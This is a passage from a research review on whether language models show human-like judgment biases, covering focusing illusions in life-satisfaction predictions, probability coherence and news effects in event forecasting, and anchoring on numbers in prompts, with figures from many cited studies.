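Apart from the California study, the best-known human example of the focusing illusion is about money. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) argued in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* that people exaggerate how much income affects happiness, partly because they focus on conventional achievements when they evaluate a life. According to the blog post *Would you be happier if you were rich?* (2012), people guessed that the share of time spent unhappy would differ by 32 percentage points between those earning under $20,000 and those earning over $100,000. The actual difference was 12 points, a weight ratio of 2.7. All four models underrated income, whereas they should have overrated it if they had simply picked up popular beliefs about money.

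The contradiction is weaker than it looks because the 2006 figures are about how often people feel unhappy, not how satisfied they are with their lives. *Inequality and Social Rank* notes that income matters more for life satisfaction than for day-to-day emotions. Its effect on emotions is therefore easier to overrate.

The models' error also depends on how developed the country is. Pataranutaporn and colleagues split the countries in half by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Satisfaction rises faster with income in the less developed half, but the models predicted nearly the same rise in both. They underestimated the rise in less developed countries and overestimated it in more developed ones. Kahneman and colleagues found that Americans also overestimate how much income matters, so in countries like the United States the models probably err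 in the same direction as people.

The overall result is different for newer models, which slightly overrate income. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Respondents had placed their household on one of ten income steps. Each step up was associated with 0.217 points more satisfaction in the real answers and 0.239 to 0.284 points more in the predictions, so the weight ratios were between 1.1 and 1.3.

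The two studies measure different things, so they don't show that newer models have reversed the error. The 2025 estimates compare people who match on the other factors, whereas the 2026 estimates compare everyone on one income step with everyone on the next, and people on higher steps are also more educated and less often unemployed. A model that overrates the effects of education and unemployment could therefore predict too large a gap between rich and poor even if it underrates the effect of income itself.

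Powdthavee also took 2,000 profiles and changed only the income line, giving each profile all ten income steps in turn. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions rose by 0.154 points per step, or about 1.4 points from the bottom step to the top. The increase per step was roughly three fifths of the 0.262 points in the same model's predictions for the full sample. The rest of the full-sample increase probably comes from other lines in the profiles that correlate with income.

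### Invented variables and added findings

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on associations between words. For instance, public discussion treats education as a mark of success, so a model may link it to satisfaction more strongly than the data justify. The researchers tested for this reliance on word associations by using variables that nobody could have written about.

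The researchers had another model write fake research papers about pairs of invented habits. In one set, listening to unicorn voices every day raised life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations (about 0.7 points on this survey), and having a dinosaur companion lowered it by the same amount. The researchers placed five other habits between these two, ordered by similarity of meaning, such as hearing messages from mythical beings and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The papers never mentioned these five. The models read the papers and then predicted satisfaction for real survey profiles to which the researchers had added one of the seven habits.

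GPT, Gemma and Llama also applied the findings to the five habits that were not in the papers. The shift in their predictions for these habits changed gradually from one end of the series to the other. This gradient reversed when the papers reversed the two findings, and it did not appear when the papers were about unrelated inventions. Claude's predictions leaned in the same direction, but the differences from the control condition were not statistically significant.

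This is good evidence that the models extend a finding to things with a similar meaning, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. Someone who believed that unicorn voices make people happier could reasonably expect messages from mythical beings to help too, and scientists often generalize from one treatment to similar ones. We also learn little about focusing from the experiment, because the added habit appeared in the profile whether or not the model had read the papers, so any effect of merely mentioning the habit cancels out in the comparison.

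Claude had also predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as Americans or more so, although they report much lower satisfaction. The researchers tried to correct this error by adding to the prompt the true finding that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Claude then predicted lower satisfaction in all four countries than in the United States. Its errors for those countries shrank substantially but did not disappear.

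The sentence also changed predictions for Latin America and for countries such as Germany and Japan, and it apparently changed how much weight the model gave to personal factors like income and health. A fact about African averages is no reason to change how much a German's income counts. This suggests that unrelated content in a prompt can shift the weight a model gives to other factors, as a focusing illusion would require, but the researchers present it as a side effect, and the evidence is preliminary.

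### Wrong weights without a focal factor

Every profile in the 2025 study presented the factors in the same way, as items in a long list. Because no factor was singled out, the study can't show how focusing on one would change a model's predictions. The results for education and health therefore don't establish a focusing illusion, although Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that models overemphasize "conceptually prominent but empirically weak predictors".

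The pattern of errors also fits other explanations. A model may have learned that educated people are more satisfied, which is partly because they earn more. If it adds this whole advantage to a profile that already states the person's income, it counts part of the benefit twice. That would make education's weight too high even without a focusing illusion. If the models had focused too much on whatever the profile mentioned, they should have overrated income and freedom as well.

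Some words may be prominent for a model wherever they appear, because people write about them so much. But that amounts to a mistaken belief learned in training, and it doesn't imply that the weight a model gives a factor will change when a prompt singles that factor out.

The four models are also old and fairly small, and none is a reasoning model. Powdthavee tested much newer models, but they mostly answered without reasoning too. He turned reasoning off for three of the six and asked all six for a single number with no explanation. It is still unknown how models weigh these factors when they reason before answering.

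The nearest thing to an experiment on attention is about money rather than whole lives. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. In one condition, each amount had its own prompt. In another, the model rated all 40 gains and losses together. They summarized the ratings with the formula

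rating = β × amount^ρ

where β is the rating for £1 and ρ measures sensitivity to the size of the amount. At a ρ of 1, twice the money gets twice the rating. At a ρ near 0, the amount hardly matters.

When nine models rated each amount alone, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. Two of them, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts together, and their ρ rose from at most 0.20 to at least 0.87. At a ρ of 0.2, a prize ten times as large feels 1.6 times as good, while at 0.9 it feels 8 times as good. When Gemini 3 Flash rated each gain alone, it gave prizes of £2 or less about three quarters of the highest possible score.

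So the models rate a small win highly when they see it alone, which closely resembles a focusing illusion. A simpler explanation is that a single prize gives no indication of whether the top of the scale stands for £12 or £12 million, while the other prizes do. In a third condition, the model rated the amounts one at a time with its earlier ratings in view, and ρ fell between its values in the other two conditions. That fits this explanation and suggests that the list format alone wasn't responsible for the difference. There is also no true value to compare the ratings with, since the models were rating how they themselves would feel. The study shows that isolation changes a model's ratings, but not that it makes the model overrate one part of a life.

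### A direct test

The missing experiment would measure the predicted effect of the same factor, such as a long commute, in two ways. In the isolated version, the prompt describes two people who are alike except that one has a long commute, and the model predicts how satisfied each is. In the full version, the model reads two complete profiles that differ only in the commute, each in a separate conversation, and predicts each person's satisfaction. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

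| Version (illustrative numbers) | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor alone | 0.90 points | 0.30 points | 3.0 |
| Within a full profile | 0.45 points | 0.30 points | 1.5 |

The gap between the two ratios, 1.5, is the focusing effect, which corresponds to 0.45 points of life satisfaction. The model would also overrate the commute in the full profile, where nothing singles it out. This remaining error is due to a mistaken belief about the commute.

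The isolated prompt must state that the two people are otherwise alike. Without this instruction, a sensible inference would look like a focusing effect. For example, if the prompt mentions only that one person is unemployed, that person is probably also poorer and less healthy, so a good forecaster should predict a larger difference in life satisfaction than for two people with the same income and health.

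The model should also give the same kind of answer in both versions, a satisfaction score for each person. Asking "How much does a commute matter?" in one version and requesting a score in the other would risk the problem in Marks and Vollberg's study, where ratings changed with the information the model had about the scale.

A question about one factor may still suggest that the factor is important. A third version could avoid this by keeping the full profile and putting a spelling task about commuting before it, like the earlier one about the weather. If the predicted effect rose from 0.45 to 0.6 points in this version, the increase would probably not be due to a hint from the user.

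Ideally, researchers would run all three versions on factors that models overrate and on factors they underrate. If the errors come only from the models' beliefs, education should keep a ratio above 1 and freedom a ratio below 1 in every version. If focusing also affects the predictions, both ratios should rise when the factor is singled out, which could make the prediction for freedom more accurate.

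Powdthavee has already done part of this experiment by measuring the predicted effect of income within a full profile, which was 0.154 points per income step. Someone would still have to ask Claude Sonnet 5 about income alone, and estimate the effect of an income step in the survey with the other factors held constant.

Testing forecasts of how a person's life will change requires data that follow the same person over time. A long-running German survey records how satisfied people expect to be in the future and, later, how satisfied they are. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* uses this survey to measure people's forecasting errors. Researchers could give a model a respondent's answers from before a given year, ask it to predict the person's later satisfaction, and compare its forecast and the respondent's own with the satisfaction the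 respondent later reported. No published study seems to have tested models this way.

### Choosing between two lives

A model's choices can also show how much weight it gives to a factor. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers wrote 28 stories, including one about a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and never marries. They randomly varied the person's income, age at death and year of birth, and added a sentence about good health or hardship at work to some versions. They collected the model's choices before publishing the human results, so the model can't have learned those results in training.

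Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. People's own choices were inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice 74% of the time, which is still more often than the model agreed with them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% with reasoning, though both figures have a margin of error of more than 20 points.

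Choices between two lives show people's exchange rates, or how much of one good thing they would give up for another. Predictions of satisfaction can be too high or too low because a forecaster uses the scale oddly, but choosing between lives doesn't require a scale. The researchers calculated the exchange rates by dividing each factor's weight by the weight of income. The table shows the model's exchange rates relative to people's, where 1 means that they match.

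| Factor | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 1.44 | 2.26 |
| Hardship at work | 0.68 | 1.75 |

Only the 2.26 differs significantly from 1. It means that GPT-5.4's answers with reasoning traded more than twice as much income for the same increase in lifespan as people's answers did. The direct answers were closer to people's on both factors, but the order of the two stories affected them about five times as strongly as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction.

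These numbers compare the model with human choices, not with the measured effects of longevity or work on people's lives, so they are not weight ratios. If people overrate money when they choose between lives, a model that matches them perfectly has the same bias. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the model recovers people's preferences or copies their errors. A model's choices may also differ from its predictions about feelings. In Marks and Vollberg's study, the models' ratings of how gains and losses would feel did not reliably explain their gambles better than the amounts of money did.

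The results for reasoning are the most relevant to focusing. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may lead the model to concentrate on a story's most salient features, which helps it predict choices but distorts the exchange rates. They publish four sample summaries of the model's reasoning, which fit this idea because each compares the two lives on income and length of life. But all four are about the same pair of stories, and nobody has tested whether the features a summary mentions are the ones the model overweights.

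The same experiment contains an unused test of attention. For half of the respondents, the researchers added or removed one sentence about material things, such as the musician's boots, or nonmaterial ones, such as playing music with her siblings, to test whether this changes the weight people put on income. GPT-5.4 was given the same stories. The researchers report no result for the model, but the comparison would need no new data. If income has more weight in the model's predictions after an extra sentence about boots, focusing would be one explanation. Another is that the sentence shows how she used her money, which is a fair reason to think that income mattered more in her life.

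## Forecasting events: how much weight the details in the prompt receive

Someone who asks a model whether two countries will sign a trade deal by June can also describe how the deal might come about. If the description contains no new information, it shouldn't change the forecast, but such descriptions often change people's forecasts. Nobody seems to have tested whether they change models' forecasts on real forecasting questions. Researchers have, however, tested whether models' probabilities for related events are consistent with each other, and how news in a prompt affects forecasts.

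### Listing the ways an event could happen

Unpacking means replacing the description of an event with a list of ways it could happen. "The flight will be late" becomes "the flight will be late because of weather, a technical fault or some other cause". Both descriptions cover the same event, but people tend to judge the unpacked one more likely. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with support theory. On their account, people compare how much evidence comes to mind for an event A and for its alternative B. If s stands for the strength of that evidence, or support, then

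judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting A into separate ways it could happen, A₁ and A₂, can raise its support but never lower it:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a late flight has a support of 2 and a punctual one has 8, so the judged probability of a delay is 20%. If the question lists three causes of delay, each with a support of 1, the probability rises to 3/11, or 27%. If three separate questions each ask about one cause, and everything else has a support of 9, each answer is 10%. These answers sum to 30%, which is more than the 20% judged for a delay when no causes were listed.

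The difference between 20% and 27% closely resembles a focusing illusion because the list only draws attention to causes that were already possible. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) calls this difference implicit subadditivity, and calls the difference between one judgment and the sum of several (20% against 30%) explicit subadditivity. Explicit subadditivity is weaker evidence because adding judgments requires stronger assumptions about how people use the probability scale.

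### How noise can produce the same sums

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, showed that parts can exceed the whole even if attention plays no role. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, but misreads each case with a small probability d. Some cases without the event get counted, and some cases with it get missed. If the true share is P, the average estimate is

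P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

This pulls estimates toward 50%, so rare events get too high a probability. When n separate events make up a larger one, the estimates for the parts sum to (n − 1)d more, on average, than the estimate for the whole. If a flight has a 20% chance of being late and d = 0.05, the average estimate for a late flight is 23%, and the average estimates for the three separate causes sum to 33%.

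Costello and Watts's noise model also predicts that estimates for an event and its opposite sum to 1 on average, as people's estimates do. They see this as an advantage over support theory, which has to assume it. But noise doesn't explain why listing an event's causes would raise the probability given in answer to a single question, since the list describes the same event.

Language models show the pattern that noise predicts. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of future events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

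P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The sums were near zero when they had equal numbers of positive and negative terms, positive when they had one extra positive term, and larger when they had two. People show the same pattern. Larger models deviated less.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer a different explanation, in which a forecaster draws a few mental samples and combines them with a prior expectation centered on 50%. On average, this gives the same formula as Costello and Watts's, but d has a different meaning. Under either explanation, a forecaster who hedges toward 50% will give the parts probabilities whose total is too high, even without focusing on any of them, so we can't infer a focusing illusion from the sums.

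### Consistency checks on model forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns such rules into ten automatic checks. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, someone could bet against both forecasts and be sure of a profit. The guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, and it can be calculated before the election.

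A check similar to unpacking compares a model's probability for "P or Q" with the sum of its probabilities for "P" and "Q but not P". OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on 60% of the questions from forecasting sites. A failure is an error at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The failure rate doesn't show whether the parts added up to more or less than the probability of "P or Q".

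Models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate, but adjusting forecasts to pass a consistency check did not reliably make them more accurate. A model that always answers 50% passes several of the checks. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarizes later work in which training a forecaster on outcomes reduced its consistency violations, even though the training didn't target them.

The problem persists in newer systems. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on 1,587 questions and added related questions written by another model. For an event and its opposite, the average squared error of the summed probabilities was 0.047, a typical gap of about 0.22 between the sum and 1. For longer lists of outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the error was 0.224, a typical gap of about 0.47. Support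 theory and noise both predict larger gaps for longer lists. Squared error has no sign, so it is again unknown whether the sums were above or below 1.

Random variation between answers probably doesn't explain most of the violations of the sum rules. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster reduced them by 42%. If the errors were independent from run to run, averaging should have reduced them by at least two thirds.

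Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found even less randomness in gpt-oss-120B, which gave the same answer all five times to 95% of their questions about stock returns. Their worked example, chosen for its inconsistency, also shows the opposite of the unpacking effect. The model gave two return ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, but gave the combined range 0.82, more than their sum of 0.78.

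Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, reports the direction of the errors for seven current models. Each prompt contained some records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. The model gave the probability of an outcome directly and, in separate conversations, the probability of each possible cause and of the outcome given that cause. Combining these should reproduce the direct answer:

P(X) = P(z₁)P(X given z₁) + P(z₂)P(X given z₂) + …

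For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and combined answers differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Three weaker or cheaper models had larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions and so were not just noise. If unpacking were at work, the direct answer would be lower than the combined one. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to show this pattern, but Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to show the opposite.

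These results are weak evidence against a general unpacking effect in models. Potash's prompts already contained everything relevant, so asking about a cause could not add a possibility that the model had left out of its estimate. That could happen much more easily with a question about a trade deal.

### The conjunction error

The conjunction error is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the famous example, people read about a woman called Linda who sounds like a feminist, then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Forecasters can make the same error, because each added detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely.

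Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states and combinations of states in the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time with one participant's age, sex, education and home state in the prompt. People made a conjunction error, rating a combination as more likely than at least one of its parts, in 58.5% of their judgments about two states, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. In 37% of their errors, people rated the combination above both of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

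The comparison probably makes GPT-5 look better than it would in ordinary use. The model had access to its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single results came first. To make Biden's and Trump's chances in Ohio sum to 100%, it only had to subtract. Jhang (2026) points out in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that asking for related probabilities together makes the rule that links them visible, while asking separately adds variation between conversations. The election's result was also in GPT-5's training data, although the prompt instructed the model to treat it as unknown. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of vivid detail, because winning two states is hardly a story.

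A worse problem with using the original Linda-style tasks is contamination. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of an original conjunction task and incorrectly in all 500 trials of an edited version. A perfect score on the original evidently didn't mean the model would apply the conjunction rule elsewhere.

### Adding news to the question

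News often helps models forecast events. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast each of 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket on several dates. All 12 were more accurate when they had tools for searching dated news articles and running code. GPT-5.5 picked the right outcome 58% of the time with the tools and 44% without them. Forecasts improved most between dates when a lot of new evidence had appeared, which is consistent with the models learning from it.

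However, Ye and colleagues kept only events for which their archive contained enough evidence for an informed forecast. For other questions, a search may return mostly rumors and commentary.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested four models on 150 prediction-market questions that were not selected this way. The models answered each question first without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before the question was written. The table averages the results over six topics with 25 questions each.

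| Model | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.3% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0% | 62.7% |

News helped GPT-5 and hurt the other three, but each difference is only three to six questions and could easily be due to chance. Some changes within topics were much larger. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment, while GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance.

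Karkar and Chopra also examined the models' reasoning in cases where adding news changed a right answer to a wrong one. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model predicted no with a confidence of 0.85. With headlines that such tariffs were likely, it predicted yes with a confidence of 0.65, but tariffs did not exceed 150% by the deadline. Another question was whether applications for MATS, an academic program, would open in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model's answer was about the show instead of the program.

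The clearest evidence that news coverage can inflate forecasts comes from much weaker models. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 500 questions, of which only 15% resolved as yes. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

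| Model | Average forecast without news | With news | Brier score without news | With news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 49% | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 42% | 48% | 0.192 | 0.226 |

The articles contained useful information, since with news both models became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. But the news also raised their forecasts overall, which hurt their scores more than the information helped. A version of Qwen with stricter article selection and a prompt stressing base rates scored 0.184 with news, still worse than plain Qwen without news. Answering 15% every time would have given a better score, 0.127.

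Lu and Zhang then added five balanced articles on each question's topic. Average forecasts rose by another 3 to 7 percentage points, and the Brier score got worse in all three setups. This is the best evidence so far that coverage of a possible event can raise a model's forecast even when the coverage favors neither outcome. But a language model wrote the articles, so they may have been less balanced than intended. Five articles about an event may also be evidence that it is likely, though apparently poor evidence here.

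Irrelevant details can also change forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their stock questions, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way," which made gpt-oss-120B's probabilities significantly less consistent with each other. A real headline about the company and a remark that the user felt optimistic also made them less consistent. The largest increases in inconsistency were about tenfold but still small, from about 0.2 percentage points away from a consistent set of probabilities to about 2. Andrews and Sarkar measured only consistency, so their results don't show whether the notes raised the forecasts or made them less accurate.

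### Models against markets and experts

Even with news, the models that Ye and colleagues tested were less accurate than the market. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a Brier score of 0.546 against 0.498 for Polymarket's prices on the same dates. Most of these questions had several possible outcomes, which makes the scores higher than on yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right outcome 57.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the market. Traders may have had information missing from the news archive, and models released since the study may have narrowed the gap.

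A market price is hard to beat because it combines the views of many people with money at stake. Models probably do better against individual experts. Yuan and colleagues describe the best forecasting systems as "competitive with expert human forecasters", but their experiment compares forecasting methods with each other, not with people. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets, and 0.138 after a second model reconciled its forecasts for related questions.

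### Telling good updating from overweighting

A forecast that rises after a news report may have risen by the right amount. Bayes' rule gives that amount:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Suppose an event has a 15% chance, or odds of 15 to 85, and a report is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen. The odds become 30 to 85, a 26% chance. A forecaster who jumps to 50% has treated the report as almost six times as likely instead of twice.

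For a single event, nobody knows the true ratio. The 65% tariff forecast favored the wrong outcome, but a good forecaster who says 65% should be wrong about a third of the time. Karkar and Chopra also picked their cases because the news had misled the model, so the cases illustrate overweighting but don't establish it.

Outcomes over many questions can show whether forecasts moved too far. Forecasts did move too far in Lu and Zhang's study, where the average forecast was already well above the share of events that happened and then rose further. Ye and colleagues show that updating helped overall, but an update can improve a forecast and still be too large. For example, if the right forecast is 80%, moving from 20% to 95% is an improvement even though it overshoots. We don't need outcomes to judge the effect of the note about coffee, because the note has no bearing on stock returns and any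 effect is an error.

Flaws in such studies can hide overweighting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns that search engines can leak later information even with a date limit, because publishers update old articles. This makes news look more useful than it was at the time. Lu and Zhang reduced this risk by using the date a crawler saved each article. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that yes-or-no questions written from news articles are biased toward things that happened. On such questions, a model that overrates every event it reads about would look accurate.

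None of these studies isolates the effect of describing a path to an event. One way to do so is to have a model list ways a trade deal could come about, then ask it for the probability of a deal in new conversations, with and without the list. The list adds no facts the model lacked, because the model wrote it. A third version could include the model's list of ways the deal could fail. If the first list raises the forecast and the other lowers it, the forecast depends on which possibilities the prompt includes. If both lists move it in the same direction, the extra thought is the more likely cause. Repeating this for several hundred questions with known outcomes would also show which version produces the most accurate forecasts.

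## Anchoring: how a number in the prompt moves an estimate

Anchoring is easier to study than the effects of news or scenarios because the anchor can be irrelevant to the question. If a number from a slot machine changes a forecast, the change is an error. A list of ways a trade deal could fail is harder to judge, because it might remind the forecaster of something relevant. Researchers still disagree about whether better models anchor less, mostly because they have used different questions and different kinds of anchor.

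### Measuring the pull

For quantities that can be wrong by a factor of ten, such as populations or prices, the anchoring index (the shift in estimates divided by the distance between the anchors) works better on a logarithmic scale:

index = [ln(E_high) − ln(E_low)] / [ln(A_high) − ln(A_low)]

Here A_high and A_low are the anchors, and E_high and E_low are the estimates that follow them. Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 66.7, each off by a factor of 1.5. A model estimates 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one. The numerator is ln(110/95), or 0.147, and the denominator is ln(150/66.7), or 0.81, so the index is about 0.18.

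The ordinary index is also 0.18 here (15/83.3), because the anchors are close together. The two versions differ when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and estimates of 50 and 200, the ordinary index is 0.15 and the logarithmic one is 0.30. The logarithmic version treats halving and doubling as equally large changes. On the ordinary scale, almost all of the distance between these anchors lies above 100.

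The formula doesn't use the true value, so the index measures how much the anchors move the estimate, not how accurate the estimate is. A model that answers 300 both times has an index of 0, even if the true value is far from 300.

### Fjords and pelicans

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. A reasoning model drafted the questions, and people selected ones that models were unlikely to answer correctly. In 60 of the questions, the model first compares a quantity with an anchor ("How many fjords are there in Norway? Is it higher or lower than 2500?") and then estimates it. In the other 40, the model first reads an irrelevant number, as in "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then estimates something like the weight of a pelican.

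Each question was put to 11 models, usually 100 times per condition. A comparison question counted as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the ordinary anchoring index was above 0.4. People's average index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
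|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

Larger models generally anchored less, and the two reasoning models anchored least overall. The reasoning models anchored on 19 and 20 of the 60 comparison questions, only slightly fewer than GPT-4o's 22, and these models also differ in size and training. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models in simulated price negotiations.

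The smallest models' scores are probably too high. For the irrelevant-number questions, Huang and colleagues measured how much the answer changed in either direction, so shifts away from the anchor also counted. A model whose answers vary a lot between runs will easily reach their threshold of a 20% change, and then even a slight average shift can make the question count as anchored. They also ignored the sign of the index for comparison questions, so movement away from the anchor was counted as movement toward it.

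### Forecasts with a hint

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that anchoring persists in stronger models. Their 62 questions come from Play the Future, a game in which people predict numbers such as temperatures, share prices and upvotes. Every prompt includes a basic fact, and some add a low or a high hint. For example, one question asks for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 PM on Sunday. The basic fact is last Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the hint is a player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F.

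Lou and Sun asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question 30 times per condition. They report 162 differences between the answers after the two hints, only 11 of which went against the direction of the hints. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor telling it to ignore the hint was enough to remove the effect.

These results are about the direction of the shift, but models that shift in the same direction can differ in how far they move. On one question, where the two hints were 600 apart, all three models followed the hints. The answers moved by 123 in GPT-4, 317 in GPT-4o and 399 in GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three, which gives indexes of 0.21, 0.53 and 0.66.

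Most of these hints are also evidence. Tom may know something about the weather in Ottawa, so a good forecaster who reads his prediction should lower the estimate a little. Lou and Sun show that models use such hints, but not that models use them too much. Their results when they told models to ignore the hint are better evidence of bias, because a model that still uses the hint is not following the instruction. However, the three models they tested are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

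### A random number or a reliable source

Newer experiments vary how reliable the number appears. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang, who calls AnchorBench the work most relevant to his experiment's design, keeps the number the same and changes only its stated source.

Jhang used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition, Jhang told the model that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. In the other, Jhang attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". A forecaster who doesn't know the answer should use the number only in the second condition.

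When models gave a single direct answer, the average logarithmic index for random numbers was 0.946 in Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning turned off, and 0.039 in gpt-oss-120b. If the truth is 100 and the estimates are centered on it, these indexes correspond to answers of about 147 and 68 for Qwen3-8B, almost the anchors themselves, and about 102 and 98 for gpt-oss-120b. Jhang describes the indexes of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as small. The preregistered test found no significant pull from random numbers in Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, which doesn't prove there was none.

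In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions, so Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. A model that can recall how many fjords Norway has can ignore a wrong number from any source, so its low anchoring index is weak evidence of how a random number would affect it when it is uncertain. Most of the questions came from a set that Huang and colleagues had chosen because they were unfamiliar to models, so a test of anchoring can evidently become a test of knowledge within about a year and a half.

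The stated meaning of a number also matters when the number is in a picture. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), six models that process images scored 700 pictures, each with one of six numbers from 0 to 10 embedded in it. The number explained between 18% and 77% of the variance in the scores, depending on the model. In another test on three small models, the size of the effect depended on what the accompanying text implied about the number, but none of the wordings removed it.

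Scores from earlier evaluations can have a similar effect when models grade work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seeing a previous score lowered the new scores in seven of eight models, with the largest drop (0.71 points) in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The prompt also presented the work as a revision, so the number was not the only difference from the control prompt. A previous score is often useful information, but someone who wants an independent second opinion would not want the model to use it.

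### Why the findings differ

Estimates of anchoring vary widely even for the same model. GPT-4o had an average index of 0.34 on Huang and colleagues' comparison questions and 0.53 on the question from Lou and Sun's study whose hints were 600 apart. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reported an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o in a single pricing scenario. GPT-4.5 had an index of 0.06 in that scenario, and three other models gave the same answer every time. The results from this scenario are weak evidence about other prices or products.

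Studies disagree about stronger models partly because they use different rules for counting a question as anchored. Lou and Sun check whether answers move in the direction of the hints, while Huang and colleagues require an index above 0.4. A model with an index of 0.1 on every question would look consistently biased under the first rule and unbiased under the second.

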